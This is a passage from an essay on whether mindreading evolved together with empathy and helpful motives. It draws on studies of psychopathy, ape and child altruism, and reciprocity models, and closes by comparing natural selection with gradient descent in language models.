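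According to the simulation account, which Alvin Goldman defends, Ben uses his own mind as a model of Ana's. He imagines being in her position and attributes his own reaction to her. Because he relies on that reaction, he does not need to know much about pain in general.

Inferring another person's feelings and simulating them can lead to the same belief, but the two methods may have different side effects. Inferring that Ana is in pain need not be unpleasant, but simulating her pain might be. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* explains that simulating an emotion partly activates the observer's own emotional, sensory and motor systems, and that people's faces tend to copy the expressions they see. Beliefs seem easier to simulate without side effects. Ben can imagine expecting the cake to be in the cupboard without expecting it there himself, but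 even a weak pain response is unpleasant.

Brain imaging has not settled which account is right. In some experiments, watching other people activates brain regions that the observers use for their own actions, which suggests simulation. In others, the activity looks more like detached inference. *Toward a second-person neuroscience* warns that the two kinds of experiment set people different tasks, and that each may presuppose the account it is meant to test. People may also use both methods. Ben could simulate Ana's pain and still need general knowledge to work out that she is too embarrassed to mention it.

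### The perception-action model

In 2002 Stephanie Preston and de Waal proposed a mechanism by which one animal could share another's feelings. In their perception-action model, paying attention to another's state automatically activates an animal's own neural representations of similar states. These trigger matching bodily responses unless inhibited. The effect should be stronger when the two animals are similar or socially close.

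De Waal cites several findings that fit the model. Part of the insula, a region folded inside the cortex, becomes active both when people feel disgust and when they see someone else look disgusted. People's facial muscles respond to pictures of expressions shown too briefly for them to notice. Mice that see other mice in pain react more strongly to their own pain.

De Waal compares empathy to a Russian doll. At the centre is emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's emotional state, as when one newborn's crying makes others in the room cry. The outer layers are concern for the other individual and an understanding of its situation. De Waal thinks these layers build on the core and get much of their motivation from it. Without the core, he writes, taking another's perspective could lead to torture as easily as to helping. He therefore agrees with the exaptation argument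 about perspective-taking on its own, but does not think perspective-taking usually occurs on its own in humans and other apes.

Preston and de Waal also suggest that empathy was partly a by-product of how brains work. They argue that nervous systems came to link perception closely with action for more basic reasons than helping, such as the need to dodge an attacker. Group life and parental care then gave animals further reasons to respond to one another's emotions.

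### A by-product of modelling rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, give a different account in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with ancestors who needed to know which companions were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are complicated and hard to predict, but these ancestors had brains much like their companions'. They could use their own brains as templates, adopt a companion's preferences and state of knowledge, and see what thoughts followed.

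Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that our ancestors evolved a special mode for pretending to be someone else, and that this mode was not perfectly separate from their own feelings. When we see somebody drop a rock on their toe, we automatically imagine what is happening in their head, and we wince. Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection later reused the same machinery for modelling oneself. Carruthers also thinks that people read other minds before their own, although he does not think they do it mainly by simulation.

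In this story, selection favoured predicting other people, enemies included, at least partly because it helped in competition. Shared pain began as a by-product of the method of prediction, or what Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. The origin of mindreading would then have biased its later use towards concern, but we could not have predicted that direction from what mindreading was for. A species facing the same competition might have acquired the same skill through explicit calculation, without wincing at anyone's injuries. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar contrast with AI systems, which do not start with a humanlike brain to use as a template.

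They call this "one guess" and say the real story is probably more complex and may go back long before primates. The evidence from mice supports that qualification. Mice catch one another's pain, and there is little reason to think they also model one another's plans. If emotional contagion is that old, it cannot have begun as a by-product of modelling rivals. Modelling may still have extended it to situations that contagion alone would not cover. For example, Ben might feel embarrassed for Ana when she looks happy but does not know she has spinach on her teeth.

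The conjecture also has to explain why people still feel some of the pain they perceive in others. A fighter who winces at every blow he lands is at a disadvantage, so we might expect selection to have separated self from other more completely. Perhaps it could not do so without damaging the ability to predict people. Or shared pain may have persisted because it made people better parents and allies. In that case it would be more than a by-product, and part of the bias would come from its usefulness in parenting and alliances.

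### People who understand but do not seem to care

Studying psychopathy can test how closely understanding others' feelings and sharing them go together today, although it cannot show which evolved first. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes psychopathy as a set of personality traits that include impulsivity, low empathy, and manipulating and exploiting others. Estimates of its prevalence range from about 1 to 4.5 per cent among adults in general and from 10 to 35 per cent among prisoners. Clinicians usually assess prisoners with the Psychopathy Checklist, a rating scale, while studies of the general population mostly use questionnaires and treat the traits as a matter of degree.

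If people must share others' feelings to understand them, those with strong psychopathic traits should be poor mindreaders. If understanding does not require sharing, they could read minds well and remain unmoved. Song and colleagues combined 142 results from 42 studies, with 7,463 participants in all. A negative correlation means that people with stronger psychopathic traits did worse at mindreading.

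| Tasks or participants | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and participants | −0.126 | −0.168 to −0.083 |
| Reading thoughts, intentions and beliefs | −0.146 | −0.236 to −0.056 |
| Reading feelings | −0.118 | −0.163 to −0.071 |
| Tasks meeting a strict definition of mindreading | −0.112 | −0.179 to −0.045 |
| People in the community | −0.170 | −0.218 to −0.123 |
| People in prisons and psychiatric institutions | −0.107 | −0.237 to 0.023 |

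The overall correlation between psychopathic traits and mindreading is reliably below zero but very small, and the two share less than 2 per cent of their variance. If the scores follow bell curves, about 46 per cent of people with above-average psychopathic traits will also be above average at mindreading, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. We would expect a much stronger negative correlation if people could not understand others without caring about them.

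If people mainly understood feelings by sharing them, those with psychopathic traits should have had more trouble understanding feelings than thoughts. Song and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. However, they left out tests of recognising basic facial expressions, and an earlier meta-analysis had found that people with psychopathic traits do worse on those. Sharing feelings may help people notice fear or sadness on a face but matter less when they work out from a story how somebody feels.

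Most of the studies were too small to be informative alone. The typical study had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as small as the overall one, and would have needed about 388 people for an 80 per cent chance. This may help explain why individual studies disagree. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 young adults, 64 of them women, a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. Participants who scored higher on meanness, which covers callousness and a readiness to exploit people, made fewer mistakes. But the participants' average meanness score was higher than in most other community samples, and the result needs repeating before it counts for much against the meta-analysis.

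*Dissecting empathy* compares shared feeling and understanding more directly, in 110 British adults. It defines affective resonance as awareness of another's emotion that produces the same state in oneself, and cognitive perspective-taking as understanding what someone thinks or feels without necessarily responding emotionally. According to the summary in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, people with more psychopathic traits showed less resonance but were no worse at perspective-taking, whereas people with more autistic traits were worse at perspective-taking but showed no less resonance. If the two were a single ability, we would not expect each to be lower without the other.

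Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad*, reviewed 23 studies and found that psychopathy was mostly associated with a poorer understanding of others' mental states. They suggest that people with psychopathy manipulate others through methods that depend less on this understanding, such as intimidation.

### Reading minds without being asked

People taking a mindreading test are instructed to work out what somebody thinks or feels, but nobody in the kitchen instructs Ben to consider Ana's burned hand. A person could have the capacity but seldom use it unprompted, and two studies, from 2013 and 2018, suggest that this is true of people with psychopathy.

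Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 people with psychopathy and a control group while they watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way (Medical Xpress, 2013). Participants first watched the films as they would watch a favourite movie, and later with instructions to imagine what the person in the film was feeling. They also experienced the touches themselves, so that the researchers could see which brain regions responded to real touch.

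When the participants watched without special instructions, those with psychopathy showed less of the brain activity that accompanied feeling the touches themselves than the controls did. The difference became much smaller when they tried to imagine the other person's feelings. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* takes this to mean that people with psychopathy can engage with others' feelings but do not do so without instruction. It calls this interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence consists entirely of brain activity.

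Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) measured behaviour instead, using a task in which a cartoon avatar stands in a room and faces one wall. For example, two dots might be on the wall in front of the avatar and one on the wall behind it, so the participant sees three dots and the avatar sees two. When people have to say how many dots the avatar sees, their own view slows them down and causes mistakes. More surprisingly, as *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* explains, the avatar's view can also interfere when people only have to report their own. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, and many think it occurs because people take the avatar's perspective without meaning to.

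Drayton and colleagues tested male prisoners, of whom Song and colleagues list 22 as having psychopathy and 28 as a comparison group. The prisoners with psychopathy accurately reported an avatar's view when asked to, and their own view interfered about as much as it did for others. But when they reported their own view, the avatar's view did not interfere in the usual way. Prisoners who showed less of this interference tended to have more assault charges. One of the researchers, Arielle Baskin-Sommers, told Medical Xpress (2018) that psychopaths seem able to consider other people's thoughts, but only when they have a specific goal.

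Someone who considers other people's pain only when it is useful is close to the agent that the exaptation argument describes, who uses mindreading only when it serves a current goal. Most people seem to differ from such a person less in what they can work out about others' feelings than in what triggers them to do it. If Ben automatically registers Ana's pain, it can affect him before he has decided whether he wants to know about it. A person who considers her pain only when it is useful has already chosen a goal before thinking about it.

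The dot task may not measure mindreading. The avatar may draw people's attention to one wall, as an arrow would. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes an experiment in which arrows and two-coloured blocks also produced interference. But avatars produced the most, and only their effect correlated with how much people said they took others' perspectives. Other evidence against the mindreading explanation includes the simplified dot task, in which neither children nor adults took the avatar's perspective automatically. If the interference comes from attention, prisoners with psychopathy may have been unusually good at ignoring whatever was irrelevant to the task. This could still explain why they overlook other people's distress, but the explanation would concern their attention rather than mindreading specifically.

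The evidence that people with psychopathy can share feelings on request is even weaker. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 with high psychopathy scores, 44 with intermediate scores and 40 with low scores. Those with high scores showed the expected responses in brain regions linked to pain and empathy when they imagined themselves in pain, but not when they imagined somebody else in pain. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports a similar result from a later experiment with 100 female students. More callous students had weaker electrical brain responses to pictures of injuries when they imagined another person in the situation, but not when they imagined themselves in it.

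Decety's study had about twice as many people with high psychopathy scores as Meffert's, and it gives good reason to doubt that a simple instruction restores normal empathy. But *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* rightly points out that most experiments record only what people with psychopathy feel spontaneously, so a weak response does not prove that they are incapable of a stronger one. Their spontaneous responses are also not always weak. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, scenes of violence produced more brain activity in psychopathic offenders than in controls, including in the insula. Insula activity can accompany shared pain, but it could also accompany excitement or close attention.

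The behavioural tests therefore support firmer conclusions than the scans. They show that people with strong psychopathic traits can work out what others think and feel nearly as well as anyone else. So the exaptation argument's description of mindreading as a source of beliefs is correct. Most people often share another person's feelings when they understand them, but understanding does not depend on sharing.

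### From shared distress to concern

Even people who share another's feeling may not be kind. Ben could stop feeling bad about Ana's burn by running cold water over her hand, or by going into another room and turning up the radio. Psychologists call this self-centred reaction personal distress and distinguish it from sympathy, which is concern for the other person.

Animals show the same ambiguity. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food, but the one that gave more food also shocked another monkey. After seeing this, most switched to the other chain. One stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another for twelve. They may have cared about the other monkey, but de Waal accepts that they may only have wanted to avoid an upsetting sight. Rats pressed a bar to lower a distressed rat hanging in a harness. But when another rat was squeaking and jumping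 from electric shocks, they crouched in the farthest corner instead of pressing a bar that would have stopped the shocks.

Sharing another's distress can also leave an individual open to manipulation. Young apes throw very noisy tantrums when their mothers start to wean them, which distress the mother and may get her to give in. The infant benefits from her response to its feelings whether or not it needs the milk.

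Cruelty can depend on understanding what another person feels. A torturer has to know what hurts, and a person who wants revenge may enjoy a victim's pain more if they imagine it vividly. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, the psychopathic prisoners in Decety's study had increased activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined others in pain. This region is involved in reward, so they may have enjoyed imagining the pain, though the region also responds to striking things that aren't rewarding. But they showed little sign of sharing the pain. If they did enjoy it, this is evidence that understanding can serve cruelty, but not that shared feeling can.

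One reply to these objections is that contagion becomes concern when an animal also understands what is wrong. De Waal notes that chimpanzees often put an arm around the loser of a fight, whereas researchers who looked for such comforting in monkeys have hardly ever found it. Macaque mothers do not comfort even their own young after a fight. Monkeys also catch one another's emotions, so contagion alone cannot be enough to produce concern. De Waal thinks that apes can also recognise that the distress is someone else's and assess what caused it.

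Knowing that another's suffering is the cause of one's own bad feeling may be necessary for concern, but it does not seem to be sufficient. Psychologists have found that preschoolers, students and elderly people who have trouble controlling their emotions tend to be more distressed by others' suffering and to help less. Many of them presumably know who is suffering and why. They may lack self-control rather than good will, since someone who panics at the sight of blood can badly want to help. But a person who knows the cause of a bad feeling can still escape it rather than help. To prefer helping, Ben also has to want Ana's hand to stop hurting, even when he cannot see it.

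De Waal's most striking examples are of apes that seem to have wanted to help others. Chimpanzees cannot swim and are terrified of water, yet in zoos with moats some have tried to save companions from drowning, and one adult male died trying to reach an infant. We cannot know what he felt, and we cannot rule out from an anecdote that he was reacting recklessly to the commotion. But if he had only wanted to end his own distress, he could have moved away from the water.

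## Helpful motives that evolved alongside mindreading

People with strong psychopathic traits can understand suffering without caring about it, so mindreading does not by itself make people kind. This is compatible with the strongest form of the origin-bias claim, that one way of life favoured both mindreading and the motives that direct it. Hummingbirds, for example, have long bills and a taste for sugar. The bill does not cause the taste, but both spread because birds that fed on nectar did better with them. Early humans may similarly have lived in a way that favoured people who could work out what a partner needed and also wanted to provide it. Their descendants would then use mindreading mostly to cooperate, because they would have inherited the motive to help along with the skill.

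### A motive to share

Apes understand a good deal about what others see and are trying to do, yet they do not collaborate or build institutions as humans do. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) therefore argue that understanding intentions is not enough. They propose that shared intentionality also includes a motive to share experiences and activities with other people for the sake of sharing them.

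Wanting a result is different from wanting to achieve it with someone. Suppose Ana and Ben plan to bake a cake together, but Ben bakes it before Ana gets home. She will be pleased if she only wanted cake, but disappointed if she wanted to bake with him.

Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, describe signs of this motive in very young children. By 12 months, infants point at things simply to share their interest, and they point to inform adults of things the adults do not know, even when they gain nothing by it. In one experiment, when an adult stopped partway through a joint task, children aged 18 and 24 months encouraged him to start again. Three young human-raised chimpanzees never did this, and mostly tried to finish the task alone. After getting a toy out of an apparatus, the children often put it back to begin again, so they seem to have enjoyed the joint activity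 itself.

On this account, two lines of development meet around a child's first birthday. One is the older ability to understand what others see and intend, which other apes also have and which is used largely to compete. The other is the human motive to share, which redirected that ability, much as an exaptation takes on a new role. Skill and motive evolved together only in the abilities humans added, such as joint attention, in which two people attend to something and both know they are doing so.

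*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) summarises the history that Tomasello now proposes. About 400,000 years ago, a changing climate forced early humans to hunt and scavenge large animals in twos and threes. Nobody could eat without partners, and people preferred partners who communicated well and cooperated willingly, so both qualities spread. Later, as groups grew and competed with one another, selection also favoured conformity and loyalty to the group.

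Sauciuc and Persson think the theory exaggerates the difference between humans and apes. For example, its supporters have treated smiling and looking back and forth as signs that an infant is sharing attention. But a study of human infants in three settings and chimpanzee infants in three others found wide variation within each species and overlap between them. Infants in some human cultures do not show the expected signs. They may want to share attention but express it differently, and the same could be true of some apes.

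### Care beyond one's own young

Parental care is another possible source of helpful motives. Hrdy's account of shared child care explains why infants became good at winning adults over. It also implies that where several people help to raise each child, selection can favour adults who respond to infants other than their own. A good carer has to work out why a baby is crying and want to do something about it.

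The psychologist Anton Dijker proposes more broadly that humans have a care mechanism that evolved for protecting offspring, and that signs of vulnerability can activate it whoever shows them. People may therefore feel protective towards an injured stranger or a puppy.

In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues found support for the link between shared child care and helpfulness. They gave groups from 15 primate species an apparatus that let one animal deliver food to others without getting any itself. Species in which individuals other than the mother did more of the child care tended to deliver more food. Some of the most helpful were small South American monkeys, which have shown little sign of sophisticated mindreading. Shared care may therefore have produced a motive to help without the skill of mindreading.

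The parental accounts and Tomasello's also predict different biases. If helpfulness grew out of care for the young, people should be most inclined to use mindreading to help someone who seems weak. If it grew out of joint hunting, they should favour a capable partner, even one who needs no protection. Humans could have inherited both tendencies, but neither would extend goodwill to everyone.

### Helping without a reward

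If helpful motives first evolved with human ways of cooperating, chimpanzees should lack them. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 36 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and 36 children aged 18 months. Each chimpanzee watched one person take a stick from a second person and put it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the second person could not. The children saw the same with a pen. The second person then either reached for the object or only looked at it, and either offered a reward for it or did not. Each participant had ten trials in one of these four conditions.

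Chimpanzees and children both handed over the object more often when the owner was reaching for it, and the reward made no difference. Among those who saw the owner reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 children helped at least once. The children were quicker, giving 77 per cent of their help in the first 30 seconds, before the owner called them by name, compared with 47 per cent for the chimpanzees.

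Warneken and colleagues then made helping harder for participants who had already helped. The chimpanzees had to climb 2.5 metres to fetch the stick, and the children had to get past obstacles. Both groups kept helping without a reward. This time they helped about as often when the owner was not reaching as when he was, probably because they had learned from the first experiment that he wanted the object.

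Sanctuary chimpanzees might hand things to people because keepers have rewarded them for it. The third experiment therefore involved only chimpanzees. One tried to get through a door to some food, and another could release the chain that held the door shut. In a control condition, the food was behind a different door, which neither could open, so releasing the chain did not help. In the first two trials, the nine chimpanzees released the chain 67 per cent of the time when it would help and 56 per cent when it would not. By the last two trials, the figures were 89 and 39 per cent. The helpers did not beg for any of the food afterwards. De Waal already believed in ape altruism, but wrote that the result surprised him because the other animal got all the food.

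The helpers responded to reaching, which is evidence that they could recognize what another individual was trying to do. Rewards didn't affect their helping, so they also seem to have been motivated to help. The experiments suggest that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may already have had some of this skill and motivation, long before the joint hunting in Tomasello's account.

Two earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) and Keith Jensen and colleagues (2006) let chimpanzees choose between food for themselves alone and the same food for themselves plus some for a neighbour. The chimpanzees would have lost no food by choosing to feed the neighbour too, but they showed no preference for doing so. Silk and colleagues concluded in their title that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members.

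Warneken and colleagues suggest that these chimpanzees were preoccupied with their own food, and that the neighbours did not show that they needed help. In that case the apes could have had a helpful motive that the situation did not trigger. They may also have misunderstood the task. Sauciuc and Persson point out that Jensen's chimpanzees usually chose the option that would feed a neighbour, but did so just as readily when the next room was empty. Children do not do especially well in such tests either. At 18 months they chose at random, and two-year-olds were generous only when the other person said she wanted the food.

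Later experiments with simpler methods found more evidence of a motive to help. When chimpanzees could choose between tokens, they strongly preferred the kind that also fed a companion, but only if the companion was there. In another experiment, chimpanzees held down a button that gave juice to others but not to themselves. Of three groups at the same sanctuary, the more tolerant ones did this more. Upbringing and companions therefore seem to affect the motive, whatever its evolutionary history.

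Some differences between apes and children remain. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request* (Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka, 2009), two chimpanzees were put in neighbouring booths, each with the tool the other needed. They passed the tools across, but mostly when the partner asked. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), 19-month-olds gave a stranger food they wanted to eat, and some did so even when hungry.

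Children and chimpanzees may also want slightly different things when they help. People's pupils widen when they see someone in need, and Robert Hepach and colleagues have used this to measure concern. Young children's pupils returned to normal whether they helped the person or saw somebody else do it. Chimpanzees seemed more satisfied when they did the helping themselves. This may be because chimpanzees help partly to make friends, whereas children mainly want the other person to be all right.

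### Tolerance and tameness

A change in temperament can also affect how well animals appear to cooperate. In *Tolerance Allows Bonobos to Outperform Chimpanzees on a Cooperative Task*, Hare, Melis and colleagues (2007) first measured how well pairs of apes shared a feeding platform. When all the food was in one dish, bonobos ate together in an average of 2.4 trials out of four, and chimpanzees in one. They then put the platform out of reach, where a pair could get it only by pulling both ends of a rope at the same time.

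Bonobos and chimpanzees did about equally well when the food was in two separate dishes, but bonobos cooperated more often when there were only four small pieces in a single dish. In the chimpanzee pairs that succeeded, one animal took at least 93 per cent of the food, while no bonobo took more than 68 per cent. The chimpanzees' difficulty was probably not a lack of skill, because five of their six pairs had much more practice with the apparatus than the bonobos, and earlier experiments had shown that they understood it. However, the samples were small, and Sauciuc and Persson note that other studies disagree about whether bonobos are generally more tolerant.

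In 1959, researchers in Siberia began breeding foxes on a farm, choosing as parents the animals that showed the least fear and aggression towards people. They did not select for any social skill. Decades later, Hare and other researchers found that the tame foxes were better than foxes from an unselected population at using human gestures to find food.

The same breeding programme had changed both a motive and a skill, or at least how well the foxes used it. A frightened fox may be able to follow a pointing hand but watch the person for signs of danger instead. Hare and colleagues think that once animals are calm enough to use a social ability, those that are better at it gain more, so selection can then improve the ability itself. They suggest that bonobos and humans may each have gone through a similar process.

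The foxes show how selection for one trait can bring another with it, but they are not evidence that mindreading brings helpfulness. The breeders selected for temperament, and skill with human gestures followed. A fox can also use a gesture without any idea of what the person knows, and being unafraid of people is not the same as wanting to help them.

### Generosity towards strangers

People are often kind even when they have nothing to gain. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign town that you will never visit again. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money to divide with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Many people give the stranger some of it. This generosity could be left over from a past in which people who met usually met again.

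Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, modelled how this might happen. They reasoned that nobody can be certain of never meeting someone again, and that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 3. The partner plays tit for tat and starts by cooperating. If a repeated relationship lasts ten rounds, the player's total payoffs are:

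| The player's choice | One-off encounter | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 20 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |

A player who mistakes a one-off encounter for a repeated one loses 1, because defecting would have yielded 3 instead of 2. A player who mistakes a repeated encounter for a one-off one loses 17. Cooperating is therefore better on average if the chance of a repeated encounter is more than 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent. If the chance is 16 per cent, cooperating is better by an average of 0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1, or about 1.9. If only half of all partners play tit for tat and the others always defect, the chance has to be above 1 in 9.

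In the simulations, 500 agents met in pairs and saw an imperfect clue to whether they would meet again. At the start, agents that believed an encounter was a one-off almost always defected. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, so willingness to cooperate could evolve over 10,000 generations. With the same costs and benefits as above, and a 16 per cent chance that a belief in a one-off encounter was wrong, agents that held this belief evolved to cooperate 96 per cent of the time. When the chance was 7 per cent, they still cooperated 47 per cent of the time.

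In those runs the agents' beliefs were as accurate as the clues allowed, and only their motives evolved. Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing that an encounter would be repeated could evolve. These agents came to treat about 60 per cent of one-off encounters as repeated. A history of repeated dealings could leave people with generous motives or with a reluctance to believe that they will never meet someone again, and an observer might not be able to tell which.

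### Culture, conflict and confusion

Tipping is a custom, and people may be generous to strangers because they have learned that they should be. Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied 15 small-scale societies using a game in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The average offer in each society ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. A shared evolutionary past alone does not easily explain this variation, although people could inherit a generous tendency that local customs strengthen or weaken.

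Matthew Zefferman argued in 2014 that repeated dealings cannot explain cooperation in one-off encounters without cultural selection. Two of his simulations reproduced Delton's result, but in two others, with a different mix of strategies, such cooperation did not evolve. Delton and Krasnow replied in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (2014) that in those simulations it was best to start by defecting even in a long relationship, so mistaking one for a one-off encounter did no harm. They had assumed that people already returned favours, and had asked only what would follow.

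That assumption may be less safe than it looks. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated players who could give any amount, not just cooperate or defect. Strategies that gave slightly more than a stingy partner had given, but slightly less than a generous one had, repeatedly undermined cooperation, even when partners met 1,000 times. Competition between groups did not reliably produce cooperation on its own either. Repeated interaction and group competition together often did, because groups in which cooperation collapsed tended to lose to others.

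The evolved players were generous to members of their own group and ungenerous to outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern when people in Papua New Guinea played a one-off game. If they are right about how this pattern evolved, human generosity originated in both cooperation and conflict, which left people biased towards helping their own group.

Another possibility is that participants in some experiments do not understand the game. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play a game with computers in which each player could contribute to a common fund. The computers could not benefit from the money, but many people still gave more when the computers gave more, as if they were returning a favour. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for giving in the dictator game, where anyone can see that giving money away means having less.

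People may also understand the rules but doubt that their choices are anonymous. Delton and colleagues cite experiments in which generosity fell when participants could see for themselves that nobody would identify them. They also cite a study in which people gave more when a computer displayed a pair of eyes, but later meta-analyses found no reliable effect of such images. Doubts about anonymity could be left over from life in small groups, or they could be a sensible response to experimenters, who sometimes deceive people.

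Generosity in one-off encounters is thus a plausible example of an old motive operating in new conditions, but culture probably explains a good part of it. It also has no direct connection with mindreading, because Delton's agents judged how long a relationship would last, not what their partners thought.

### One cause with two effects

Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2010) argue in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* that cooperation and mindreading evolved together. People benefit from exchanging favours with non-relatives if cooperators can find one another and avoid cheats. Signs of kinship, such as having grown up together, are fairly reliable, but people can hide or fake their intentions. Better mindreading would have made cooperation safer, and as cooperation increased, mindreading would have become more useful.

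They support this with an experiment in which participants chose which records to check in a story about volunteers who assigned children to schools and might break the rules. Participants were about 20 percentage points better at choosing the records that could expose cheating when the volunteers' own children stood to benefit. Giving the volunteers an opportunity to cheat had a similar effect, and so did suggesting that they would break the rules on purpose rather than by accident. The participants were clearly sensitive to motives, but adults could have learned this from experience. They were also using mindreading to detect cheating, so even if the skill evolved for cooperation, part of its function may have been to help people be suspicious of others.

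If mindreading and helpful motives share a cause, they will occur together in a species even though neither produces the other. If mindreading instead produced helpful motives, improving it should make people more helpful. But when researchers taught three-year-olds about beliefs, the children lied more to win sweets. That result counts against the idea that mindreading automatically brings kindness, but not against a shared cause.

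For the same reason, the weak correlation between mindreading and helpfulness in children is weak evidence for or against a shared evolutionary cause. Hummingbirds with longer bills don't necessarily like sugar more than other hummingbirds do, even though both traits help them feed on nectar. One way of life could have given nearly all humans both mindreading and a wish to help, while the differences between individuals came from other genes and from upbringing.

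Mindreading and helpful motives can also change independently. Chimpanzees and bonobos seem to understand the rope task about equally well but differ in how willing they are to share the food. People with strong psychopathic traits have nearly normal mindreading but much less concern for others. Someone who has both the ability and the motive may lose some of the motive after years in a job that rewards outwitting people, and still read them just as well.

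During childhood, helpful motives may support the development of mindreading, rather than the reverse. If Moll and Tomasello are right that children learn about perspectives through joint attention, a child with no wish to share attention would miss much of the practice. Other motives could supply some of it, since a child who wants to win arguments also has reason to notice what people think. On the shared-cause view, mindreading and helpfulness occur together mainly because the same individuals benefited from both over their evolutionary history, so a mindreader with a different history could have the skill without the motive.

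## Natural selection and gradient descent compared

Unlike humans, language models acquire their skills by gradient descent, so how much the evidence from apes and children applies to them depends partly on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection. The two are mathematically very similar.

### Two equations of the same form

Biologists often predict the evolution of measurable traits, such as body size or tameness, with an equation that Russell Lande introduced in the 1970s:

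Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ ln *W̄*.

Here *z̄* is the list of a population's average trait values, and Δ*z̄* is how much they change in one generation. *W̄* is mean fitness, roughly the average number of surviving offspring. ∇ ln *W̄* is the selection gradient, which *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines as the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to the average trait. It is steep where a small increase in a trait would raise fitness a lot. *G* is the genetic covariance matrix, a square table with a row and column for each trait. As *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* explains, its diagonal entries are genetic variances, which measure how much individuals differ in ways they pass on to their offspring. The other entries are covariances, which measure how strongly genetic differences in one trait are associated with those in another.

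The rule by which gradient descent updates a network has the same form:

Δ*θ* = −*η* ∇*L*.

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters and ∇*L* for the slope of its error, *L*. The step size *η* takes the place of *G*, but it is a single number and does not link one parameter to another. The minus sign means a network moves down its slope, while a population moves up. The difference is only a convention, because raising log fitness is the same as lowering its negative.

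A small example shows why variance appears in Lande's equation. Suppose half the animals in a population have a trait value of 1 and leave two offspring each, and the other half have a value of 3 and leave four. The offspring are exact copies of their parents. The average trait value starts at 2 and rises to (2 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 6, or about 2.33. The equation gives the same answer. Mean fitness is 3 and each extra unit of the trait adds one offspring, so the slope of log fitness is 1/3. Multiplying this slope by the variance, which is 1, gives the rise of about 0.33. If the animals had all been alike, the variance would have been zero and the average would not have changed. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives the general equation by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness follows nearly a straight line across the traits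 present.

Genetic covariances could explain why the Siberian foxes became better at using human gestures although their breeders had selected only for tameness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the genetic variance of tameness is 0.5 and its covariance with skill at using gestures is 0.2. If the selection gradient is 0.3 for tameness and zero for skill, tameness rises by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 in a generation and skill by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Correlations with unmeasured traits can also keep a trait from changing when biologists expect it to, or make it change in the opposite direction.

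In simple gradient descent, a parameter with a slope of zero does not change. But a network's behaviour depends on many parameters at once, and training one behaviour may alter another that depends on the same parameters. Vanchurin likens the parameters to an animal's genes and the activity of the network's neurons to the animal's traits. Two traits can likewise change together when they depend on the same genes.

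Other researchers have made the connection more exact. In 2021 Stephen Whitelam and colleagues showed that if a computer makes small random changes to a network, and is more likely to keep those that reduce its error, the result approximates gradient descent with random noise. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that their rule for keeping changes comes from physics, not biology. Grimmer proves that gradient descent can faithfully simulate the evolution of an asexual population if the programmer adds noise to represent genetic drift, the chance changes that occur in small groups. The strength of this noise has to match the mutation rate and any change in the group's variation. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, can simulate evolution this way only after Grimmer alters its momentum term, which keeps the parameters moving in the direction of recent steps.

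Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, fits Lande's equation, gradient descent, Adam and many other methods into one formula:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*.

The force *f* is usually the slope of performance, and *M* is a matrix that rescales the step in each direction. The bias *b* covers momentum and similar effects, and *ξ* is noise. In nature, the variation in the population determines *M*, whereas an algorithm's designers choose it.

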